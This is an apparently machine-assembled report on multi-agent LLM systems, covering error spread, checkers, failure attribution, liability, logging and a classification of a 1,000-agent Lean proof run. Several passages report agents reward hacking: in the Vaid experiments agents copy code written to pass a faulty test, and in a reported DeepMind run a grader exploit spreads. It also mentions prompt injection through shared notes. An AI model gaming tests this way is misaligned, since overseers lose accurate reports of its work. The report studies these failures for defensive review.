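|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 49% | 23% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 100% | 64% | 30% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 100% | 82% | 27% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 21% | 49% | 26% |

For every model, the graph that kept more useful information also spread more false information. The evidence is much stronger for useful information, where the shape of the graph explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far the marked item traveled, depending on the model. For false statements, the differences between the five graphs were statistically significant only for Llama. The 100% for the full mesh is expected, because every agent there hears the first agent directly. Each graph had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference between graphs.

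Converging graphs lost information mainly where branches met. With GPT-4.1 mini, agents that received the marked item failed to pass it on in 33% of cases in converging graphs and 16% in chains. In one task, an agent reported a "Critical Security Constraint" that all software images had to come from an approved private registry. The agent that merged this report with another wrote a complete deployment file but omitted the restriction.

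An agent that compares several inputs may discard the odd one out, whether it is a mistake or the only correct warning. This is a drawback of the design that did best in the study by Huang and colleagues. A reviewer should therefore check how the merging agent is required to handle a constraint that only one input mentions. Mazumder and colleagues propose making that agent repeat every constraint explicitly as a safeguard, but they have not tested it.

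### What a checker can stop

A checker can greatly reduce the damage without changing a system's label. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds on the linear team of analyst, coder and tester. The "Challenger" adds an instruction to every agent's profile to question the work it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message.

The team scored 76.2 on programming problems without a faulty agent and 43.3 with one. The Challenger raised the score to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and the two together to 75.0, which recovered 96% of the loss. With the Challenger alone, the team has the same agents in the same order, so it is still "linear", but the faulty agent lowers its score by only 5.5 points instead of 32.9.

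In the same study, agents in all six systems could overlook a bug when a comment in the program said it had been corrected. More obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction and the faulty agent then fixed older mistakes as well. The models in the study are old, but a reviewer can still test whether a checker examines the work itself or only its author's description of it.

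Incomplete messages are particularly hard to catch. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the system carries on with no immediate sign of trouble. Of the failures caused by a message arriving without required evidence, 76.2% were silent, compared with none of those caused by the last message never arriving. In one run, the verifier accepted a readable message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

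The second path did little to reduce silent failures. In runs with complete records, the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential system to 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. About half of the remaining failures were therefore silent. An operator who sees far fewer failures after adding a path may wrongly conclude that silent failures have become much rarer too.

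The right repair depends on the fault. Zhou and colleagues protected some runs by resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates, and others by checking the evidence and fetching it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent. Of 106 failures without protection, the first method fixed 68% and the second fixed only the other 32%. Resending corrupted evidence doesn't help because the copy has the same fault. Fetching it again works only if some route is still sound. When the fault affected every route, all 18 runs failed, even with both protections.

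### Errors that other agents copy

The opening calculation assumes that every agent has a fixed chance of error, which is wrong if one agent's mistakes influence another's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

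Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These rates have a large effect on a vote. Suppose five agents work in turn, and each cheats with probability 0.07 until a cheat appears in the record and 0.94 afterward. A majority will cheat only if the first cheat comes from the first, second or third agent and enough of the others follow. Adding up those three cases gives

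0.07 × 0.999 + 0.065 × 0.990 + 0.061 × 0.884 ≈ 0.19

A majority would therefore cheat in 19% of runs. If the agents could not see each other's work, the figure would be 0.3%. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different experiments.

A checker that rejects bad work may not stop it from spreading. In an experiment by Vaid, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that then read them, 59 cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a rejected cheat may still have shown the agents how to pass it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would have prevented the later cheating.

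Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread when no program had a label. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the programs of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating was somewhat more common in networks with random links than in those where an agent's neighbors were also linked to each other (34% versus 26%), but 12 networks were too few to establish a difference. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

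The choice of model mattered more than any of these arrangements. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so other kinds of misconduct may spread differently.

### Where the fault starts

The same fault can be harmless in one position and change the result in another. The clearest example is the star that Chataigner and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the central agent's first answers changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing, while replacing all four changed about 13.5% of the final decisions. A reviewer who tested only one outer agent would therefore overestimate how robust this star is.

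In the chain, a fault generally did more damage the closer it was to the end. With one Gemma 4 model, biased answers from the first agent changed 17% of later agents' decisions on average, while biased answers from the fourth agent changed 30% of the last agent's decisions. Later agents seem to have repaired some of the early damage.

The cycle was an exception. Its first agent speaks again at the end and makes the final decision. With Qwen3-8B, that decision changed about 14% of the time when the bias came from the fifth agent, which speaks just before the decision, but 28% of the time when it came from the fourth. The researchers suggest that the first agent could recognize an openly sexist reason but not the fifth agent's paraphrase of it. If so, a fault may sometimes be harder to catch when it starts further from the final decision.

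A fault may do more damage in an agent that assigns work than in one that carries it out. When Huang and colleagues made MetaGPT's product manager faulty, the system's programming score was 22.0, compared with 26.8 when the engineer was faulty. In CAMEL, the score was 25.3 when the agent that gives instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent that follows them was. With only 164 problems, differences of four or five points could be due to chance. The direction is plausible, though, because a worker that receives a bad instruction may have nothing to check it against.

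Whether agents recover from lost evidence also depends on the stage at which they lose it. In a set of website-administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues deleted a table that an agent had requested from a site. The agents obtained a table later in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The agents could recover because they were still using the website. When the same sequential and hierarchical systems lost the evidence after they had finished using the site, no run succeeded.

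### Questions to ask instead of the label

The experiments suggest that a reviewer should ask what paths an error can take, what checks for it, and where the fault is. The reviewer should ask these questions about a particular mistake, such as a wrong price or a missing security rule, because a system may be well protected against one but not the other.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| How many independent paths lead to the decision? | Trace each input back to the document, tool call or model that produced it. Two messages based on the same search result count as one source. |
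| Who would catch the mistake, and what happens then? | Find out what evidence the checker has, whether it can get fresh information, and whether other agents can still read rejected work. |
| Where would the mistake do the most damage? | Find the agents whose output many others read, and the last point at which anyone can correct it. |

These questions are about mistakes and bad examples inside the system. Susceptibility to deliberate misuse by a user also varies with architecture. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that no design was safest in every test.

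A reviewer with access to a safe copy of the system can test the answers by replacing one message with a faulty version and rerunning the task. The reviewer also needs to run the unchanged system several times, because some models in the study by Chataigner and colleagues often changed their decisions between runs even without a planted fault. Only changes beyond that normal variation are evidence that the fault spread.

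If there is time for only a few tests, the orchestrator's instructions and the last message before the final decision are good places to start. The reviewer should read the log even when the final answer is correct. In one set of runs by Zhou and colleagues, the flat system completed every task, but an agent had accepted faulty evidence in 97% of the runs.

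## Finding who is responsible when a system fails

Asking who was responsible for a failure can mean asking which agent's step caused it, which person or firm could have prevented it, or who must answer for it. In the hiring system described earlier, a résumé screener, a human-resources assistant and a hiring manager are all agents. Suppose the screener overlooks an applicant's nursing license, the assistant repeats the mistake and the manager rejects the applicant. The screener caused the failure. The employer could have prevented it by having a person check rejections, and the developer might have prevented it by testing the screener on more résumés. Who must answer to the applicant depends on laws and contracts, but it can't be the screener, because software can't pay damages.

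### Finding the step that caused the failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the search for the cause into a task called failure attribution. Given the log of a failed run, a person or program has to name the agent at fault and the step at which it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later actions adjusted to match. The decisive errors are the pairs (i, t) for which

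Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several pairs qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame the step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account whose job it was to catch mistakes. If the assistant was instructed to verify every applicant's qualifications, the system could still have recovered from the screener's mistake, so the assistant is at fault. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the screener is at fault because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. A developer could sensibly repair either agent, but a report that assigns blame should state which rule it used.

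Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for a particular task, and the logs of these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, Microsoft's orchestrator-based system, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs. Each named the agent and step at fault, explained the choice and marked doubtful answers. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers and discussed these until all three agreed, then checked each other's work. The annotation took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, partly because the experts had to visit websites that the agents had used. They judged the effect of a correction by reading the log rather than by experiment, so the "true cause" in the benchmark is a careful expert opinion.

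### How well automatic methods do

In the original study, GPT-4o was best at finding the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once, naming the right one in 53.5% of cases. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, barely better than the 11.6% expected from choosing a step at random.

Later methods are much better on short logs:

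| | Random choice | Original methods | Best 2026 result on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, short logs | 29.1% | 54.3% | 71.2% |
| Agent, long logs | 12.0% | 55.2% | 73.0% |
| Step, short logs | 19.1% | 25.5% | 55.2% |
| Step, long logs | 4.2% | 8.8% | 29.3% |

The 73.0% comes from *FALAT* (2026), and the other results in the last column come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). In the second paper's method, a model first maps which steps reused work from earlier ones. A second agent then follows these links backward from the failure and checks them against the log. Changing only the log's layout, by grouping each agent's consecutive steps, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in finding the step responsible from 20.6% to 48.4% on the short logs.

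There has been less progress on long logs. Bakish and colleagues' 29.3% only equals the score of a 2025 method that used GPT-4o, a much older model. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores, with Claude Opus 5 identifying the right agent in 82.1% of long logs and Opus 4.8 the right step in 39.3%. But these scores come from only 28 logs, about half the set (23 and 11 correct, respectively), so the margin of error on the step score is about 18 points.

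Methods may also score well partly by exploiting where errors usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports scores as gains over a method that uses only a step's position in the log.

Methods that are unreliable on single runs can still reveal a useful pattern across many runs. In the original study, all three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer can use that result to decide what to repair first, but it isn't enough to blame the agent for a particular customer's loss.

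### Naming the kind of failure

A developer also needs to know what went wrong. MAST, the best-known taxonomy for this, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
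| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built MAST from about 150 logs. They read the logs without a fixed list of categories, grouped the problems they found, and revised the definitions until annotators working separately agreed. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but this measures agreement on the kind of failure, not on which agent caused it. For example, "ignoring another agent's input" could be the fault of the agent that ignored a warning or the agent that worded it badly.

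MAST's categories also fit some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents have different principals, the same act can be loyal to one principal and a failure for another. For example, a seller's agent serves the seller by withholding the lowest acceptable price from a buyer's agent.

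*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of errors specifically for debates. The researchers started with 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models summarized each log, proposed labels and grouped them, and the researchers removed overlaps. The taxonomy has six broad categories, including reasoning, consensus and recovery, with 24 narrower labels below them and 11 more detailed ones below those. To check it, three people annotated each of 200 logs, at first without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fit one of its specific labels.

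Finding an agent's mistake in a log is weak evidence that the mistake caused the failure, because successful debates usually contain mistakes too. Of 500 debates that ended in a correct answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But 60% of failed debates kept a wrong framing of the problem despite later discussion, compared with 8% of successful ones, so a reviewer also has to ask why no agent corrected the mistake.

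Giving the agents better evidence helped more than changing the structure of the debates. Access to search cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. A hierarchy made answers less likely to swing back and forth but did not reduce failures overall.

### Is the cause easier to find in a centralized system?

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists "clear responsibility assignment" as an advantage of centralized orchestration. This is plausible, because the orchestrator's log should show which worker received each task and what it returned. But the log may not show how the worker reached its result. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) notes that recommended designs have workers return condensed summaries to the lead agent. If a summary leaves out a warning, the orchestrator's log can't show whether the worker found it.

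Chen and colleagues provide the closest thing to a comparison of structures. They collected 220 failures from three systems and tested a program that searches the full log and knows the correct answer:

| System | Structure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator with a fixed team | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| Captain-Agent | Controller that assembles a team for each task | 67.1% | 30.6% |
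| SWE-Agent | One agent, with its modules treated as separate components | 63.6% | 29.6% |

The results are almost identical, but none of these systems is decentralized, so the results don't settle the question. A direct test would plant the same errors in centralized and decentralized systems and measure how often people or programs find them.

Evidence is mixed on whether failures are easier to trace in systems with only one agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them is nearly perfect. But failures of SWE-Agent, a single-agent system, were no easier to trace than the others.

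A central orchestrator can also make early mistakes hard to trace. In Magentic-One, the decisive errors were concentrated near the start, when the orchestrator planned the work and assigned tasks. Programs found the right step for only 8% of early errors, 19% of middle ones and 52% of late ones. A bad plan may look reasonable until a worker fails to carry it out, and the worker's failure is then easier to see than the mistake in the plan.

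Studies disagree about how often the orchestrator causes failures, so a reviewer should not assume that it is to blame. In Chen and colleagues' data, orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of failures, while agents that browsed the web, edited code or did other practical work caused more. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) attributes most failures to the orchestrator in all four systems it covers, and up to 79% in one. Its annotators could choose only between planning errors by the orchestrator and tool errors by a worker, which may explain part of the difference.

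Structure may be more useful for predicting the kind of failure. Liu and colleagues found a strong statistical association between a system's structure and its MAST failure modes (χ² = 409.9). But if each structure was represented by a single system, as in their labeling test, the association may be due to other features of those systems.

The contents of the log mattered much more than the structure. When Chen and colleagues gave the program only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the system's configuration, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. They also estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because those logs contain only outputs.

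Sometimes a failure has no single cause. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for cases where many individually reasonable actions combine to produce harm. In these cases, even with a complete log, only the agents as a group can count as the cause.

### Who could have prevented the failure

The authority record is the best place to find out who could have prevented a failure, because it lists who could veto a plan, change an agent's permissions or stop the system. The law then determines which of these people or firms had a duty to act.

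The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to how a system is used and each firm's role. Software that filters job applications generally counts as high-risk. Its provider, usually the developer, must design it so that it records events automatically and people can oversee it. The deployer, here the employer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system in use. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for hiring systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the start date may have changed.

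Official guidance specifically for agents is mostly voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organizations limit agents' autonomy and access to tools, and define when a person must approve an action. In the hiring example, an employer following this guidance might require a person's approval before any rejection.

### Who must answer for it

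Courts and lawmakers have so far shown little interest in holding the agent itself responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer who had received wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or point to another party's fault, so evidence about what a particular agent did at a given step remains relevant.

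The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers can be liable for a defect even if they were not careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, without first working out each one's share. If a court orders a company to disclose evidence and the company doesn't, the court will presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it could help someone whose family photos an agent deleted, but probably not a rejected job applicant.

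These rules apply equally to "centralized" and "decentralized" systems. The employer has the same duties under the AI Act whether the three hiring agents form a chain or a full mesh. Ownership matters more, because if the screener belongs to another firm, the employer may control only part of the log, and the contract should specify who keeps the rest. The authority structure may also matter, for example if a court asks whether it was careless to let an agent reject applicants without review.

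### Agent identifiers and a minimum record

Even a complete log of actions may not show on whose behalf an agent acted. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier attached to an agent's messages or purchases could show the other party which system it is dealing with. It can be traced to a person or firm only if someone has verified the link, so an account name that anyone can register, as on Moltbook, isn't enough.

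Reid and colleagues also separate the agent that caused an outcome from the party that authorized its action. They think both can be traced when one organization governs all the agents, provided it has set up the necessary records in advance.

The following entries are probably the minimum for a system whose mistakes could do serious harm. The first four are based on fields that Chen and colleagues recorded, and the last two add the people and firms.

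| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The task and the list of agents, with their prompts, tools and model versions | How the system was set up at the time |
| The number and time of each step, and the agent that acted | The order of events |
| The exact input each agent received | Whether it made the mistake or inherited it |
| Each output and tool call, with the result | What the agent did and what changed outside the system |
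| Every approval, rejection, override and stop, with the name of the person or agent | Who had a chance to prevent the failure |
| Each agent's operator and principal, with a verified identifier if outsiders deal with it | Whom to ask for an explanation or compensation |

In the hiring example, the third entry would show whether the screener received the page of the résumé that listed the license. If the page was missing, the program that prepared the file may be at fault, and changing the screener's prompt would not help.

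### The cost of keeping full logs

The main objection to such a record is that it costs money and exposes private information. Storing every input can indeed be wasteful. Suppose a run has 29 steps, about the average for Magentic-One, each step produces 1,000 tokens, and each agent reads everything written before it. The outputs come to 29,000 tokens. Saving every input in full would add

1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 28) = 406,000 tokens

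Almost all of this is repetition, so the program can instead save each message once and list which messages each agent received. If it shortens or summarizes a message, it must save that version too, because that is what the agent read.

Analyzing the logs also costs money. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, reading a log one step at a time used about 88,000 tokens, five times as many as reading it all at once. A company could reserve the more expensive methods for failures that caused real harm.

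Privacy is the harder problem, because a hiring log may contain thousands of people's work histories, and everyone who debugs the system could read them. One solution is to keep the résumés in the personnel database, where access is already restricted, and store only a reference and a cryptographic fingerprint in the log. An investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm that a résumé is the one the agent read, but only as long as the employer keeps the original.

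Deleting the inputs altogether would protect privacy better, but it would make failures harder to trace. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the program found the right step 30% of the time with the full record and 19% when only the inputs were removed. For decisions that people may want to challenge, such as a rejected job application, the employer should keep the inputs at least until the deadline for a challenge passes, if data-protection law allows it. For an agent that only schedules interviews, a record of its actions and approvals may be enough.

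## A complete classification worked through

In November 2026, Anthropic published a reproduction of the Fermat proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The system that produced it is a good one for trying the whole procedure because its developers described its tools and prompts in detail. Martin reports that the 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the original team had used in August, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. That comes to roughly 2 billion tokens and 1.9 million lines.

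Anthropic also started the agents off with 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), the definitions behind those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the original team had already proved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote during the August run was a one-line statement of the goal.

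### The record

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a command line, a file editor and no internet access. A gateway connected the sandboxes to the language model, a shared database and a shared Git repository, which stored successive versions of files. Agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They submitted finished proofs to the repository's main branch, where a grader checked them.

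In the table, the last column lists questions that Martin's introduction and description of the harness (the software around the model) leave blank.

| Field | Entry | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solves a task. It is also a capability test, since a proof already existed. | |
| Owners | One owner, one goal. Anthropic ran every agent and was their principal. | |
| Number of agents | 1,000: one lead and 999 helpers | Whether agents could start others |
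| Communication graph | No direct links. Messages go through the database or repository. | Who could read or change which entries |
| Schedule | Agents work in parallel. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. | The time limit, and what happens if the lead fails |
| Aggregation rule | The main branch collects the proofs. There is no vote. | Whether anyone besides the grader had to approve a proof |
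| Instructions | The lead assigns work to the helpers. Only prompts establish this. | Whether a helper could refuse |
| Tool permissions | Every agent has the same tools. Software blocks internet access. | Who could change the permissions |
| Veto | A classifier checks every command and file edit before it runs. The grader checks proofs. | What follows a rejection, and whether the lead could reject a helper's proof |
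| Stopping | | Who could halt one agent or all of them, and whether this worked during an action |
| Human's place | No researcher steered the work. | Who read the monitor's findings, and when |
| Interaction | Cooperation toward a shared goal | |
| Roles | Anthropic wrote the lead and helper roles. The lead adds each task. | The full prompts |
| Models | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 | The exact version and settings, and what the classifier and monitor run on |
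| Checks | Lean, the grader, the classifier, and an offline monitor that reviewed every action | The Lean version, and any independent proof checkers |
| Logs | Database entries, Git history and a record of actions for the monitor | How long Anthropic keeps them, and whether agents could alter the database log |

The blank in the communication graph is important because the number of direct routes for a mistake differs by a factor of 500 depending on access rules that a reviewer would have to request. If every agent could read everything in the shared stores, the permitted graph is a full mesh with 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 directed links. If helpers could exchange messages only with the lead, it is a star with 2 × 999 = 1,998 links.

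The gateway doesn't appear in a graph of agents, but every call to the model passes through it. Anthropic could presumably halt the whole team by closing it, and an accidental failure would have the same effect. A reviewer who looked only among the agents for a single point of failure would pick the lead and miss the gateway.

Resource limits are another reason to record the infrastructure. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate virtual machines solved this without changing any agent's role.

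Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. The name "Fable" in the model entry therefore indicates safeguards as well as abilities, but an early version may not have had the same safeguards as the released one.

### What the proof checker covers

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement as written, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the intended claim. Anthropic reduced this risk by supplying the 60 statements itself, so a reviewer would mainly need to confirm that the grader rejects a proof of an altered statement.

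The Lean version belongs in the record because a proof checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus short proof that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. The bug affected every stable version up to that one.

A second checker reduces dependence on any single program. After the August run, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the agents had worked on, then ran two external tools. One confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's core checker. The other, nanoda, an independent reimplementation of that core checker, also accepted the proof.

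### Labels from three surveys

None of the three surveys below covers this system, so the labels come from applying their definitions.

| Survey | Structure | Reason | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Shared message pool | Agents post to common stores and read from them | Cooperative |
| Tran and colleagues | Centralized | One agent decides how to divide the work | Cooperation, with a role-based strategy |
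| Yan and colleagues | Hierarchical | A higher-level agent guides lower-level ones | Cooperation, through a blackboard |

The three structure labels are compatible because the first describes where messages go and the other two describe who assigns the work. Guo and colleagues' scheme would allow "centralized" as a second label if the helpers mostly communicated through the lead.

### Changing one fact at a time

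The next table shows what happens to the labels and the record after three separate changes to the original system.

| Change | Structure labels that move | Fields that move |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reviewer agent that must approve every proof | None, unless the reviewer can also overrule the lead | Number of agents, graph, schedule, aggregation rule, veto, roles, checks |
| Replace Lean and the grader with a model's judgment | None | Aggregation rule, veto, models, checks |
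| Move half the agents to another company | None | Owners, instructions, permissions, stopping, human's place, logs, and possibly models and interaction |

If the reviewer could overrule the lead, the system would have three levels of authority, and Tran and colleagues' label might become "hierarchical". Otherwise all three labels stay the same, although the reviewer could bring the project to a halt. To keep up, a single reviewer would have to read 1.9 million lines in 28.7 hours, or about 18 lines per second. Chen and colleagues note that a single queue for merging work has already been the bottleneck in other large groups of proving agents. Anthropic would need many reviewers, or one with a narrower job, such as approving new definitions.

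The veto would add little protection against wrong proofs, because Lean already rejects them. It could save work by catching false statements before anyone tries to prove them. The August agents reviewed each other's statements for this reason. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The lemma would have passed if the first agent had been the only reviewer. Both agents ran on the same model, so the second review was useful even without a different model.

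Replacing Lean with a model's judgment is the most dangerous of the three changes for the result, and it moves no labels at all. Suppose a model checks a proof as large as the original one and wrongly accepts a faulty argument for one theorem in 10,000. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that the finished proof contains at least one is

1 − 0.9999^29,511 ≈ 95%

Some of the faults might be easy to repair, but nobody would know where they were. The judge might also miss the same errors as the helpers, especially if it ran on the same model.

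A weaker checker also makes the shared stores riskier. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 formal mathematics conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through the group's shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints. A similar exploit could spread through Anthropic's database, so a reviewer should assess the checker and the message pool together.

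For the third change, suppose the lead and 499 helpers stay at Anthropic while another company runs the remaining 500 helpers under an agreement. In a full mesh, 500,000 of the 999,000 links would cross between the companies. Anthropic could cut the other company's agents off from the shared stores, but it could not stop them or change their prompts. Its sandboxes and classifier would no longer cover them unless the agreement required equivalent controls. Each company would also hold only part of the log. Notes in the database would become outside text, which an attacker could use for prompt injection.

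The move would affect the proof's correctness much less, because Lean checks a stranger's work the same way as anyone else's. Prove2Me, the platform on which Anthropic based its August harness, relies on this to let anyone's agents contribute to a shared "mission" while people check only the goal, the definitions and the main milestones. In one mission, nine agents belonging to three people wrote 81,000 lines in 16 days, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Chen and colleagues still list malicious submissions as an open problem and suggest a reputation system, since a proof checker can't stop someone from flooding the platform with useless statements.

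### How two assessors could disagree

Two assessors could classify the 1,000-agent system differently and both cite the summary of Imperatrice's article, which describes one manager with 999 assistants and also 1,000 agents that organized themselves. An assessor who focuses on who assigns the work might call the system centralized, while one who focuses on how helpers claim tasks from a database and read each other's notes might call it decentralized.

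If both fill in the record, they will probably agree on the instructions, the graph and the schedule, and see that they disagree only about the word. They may still disagree about how much the lead mattered in practice. The database could settle this if it records whether the lead assigned each finished task or a helper chose it. If the lead assigned 95% of the tasks, it directed the work, but if it assigned only 5%, the helpers mostly chose their own tasks despite the authority the prompt gave the lead.

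An assessor who learned the terms from Chen and colleagues might disagree for another reason. Their paper uses "decentralized" for agents that work without an orchestrator, but the agents on their platform also belong to different people. The August agents worked through a system based on that platform, yet Anthropic ran all of them. An assessor who classifies by ownership would therefore call that team centralized, though classifying by how agents pick their tasks might give a different answer.

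Two assessors could also list different owners for the August run. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, credits its members Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen and two collaborators with building Prove2Me. Peng was also an Anthropic researcher. One assessor might list Anthropic alone, and the other might add Columbia. Recording who operated the agents separately from who built the platform removes the conflict, but a reviewer would still need to ask who could change or shut down the platform during the run.

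Even the developer's own descriptions could reasonably lead one assessor to write "human-directed" and another "autonomous". Martin writes that the August work relied on direction from a researcher, while Anthropic's September announcement calls it largely autonomous. The announcement says people's mathematical input was limited to occasional high-level instructions, such as a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. An entry under "human's place" would be more useful because it would record that a researcher set some priorities but wrote none of the proofs. It would also show whether that researcher had to approve anything before the agents continued, which neither label does.
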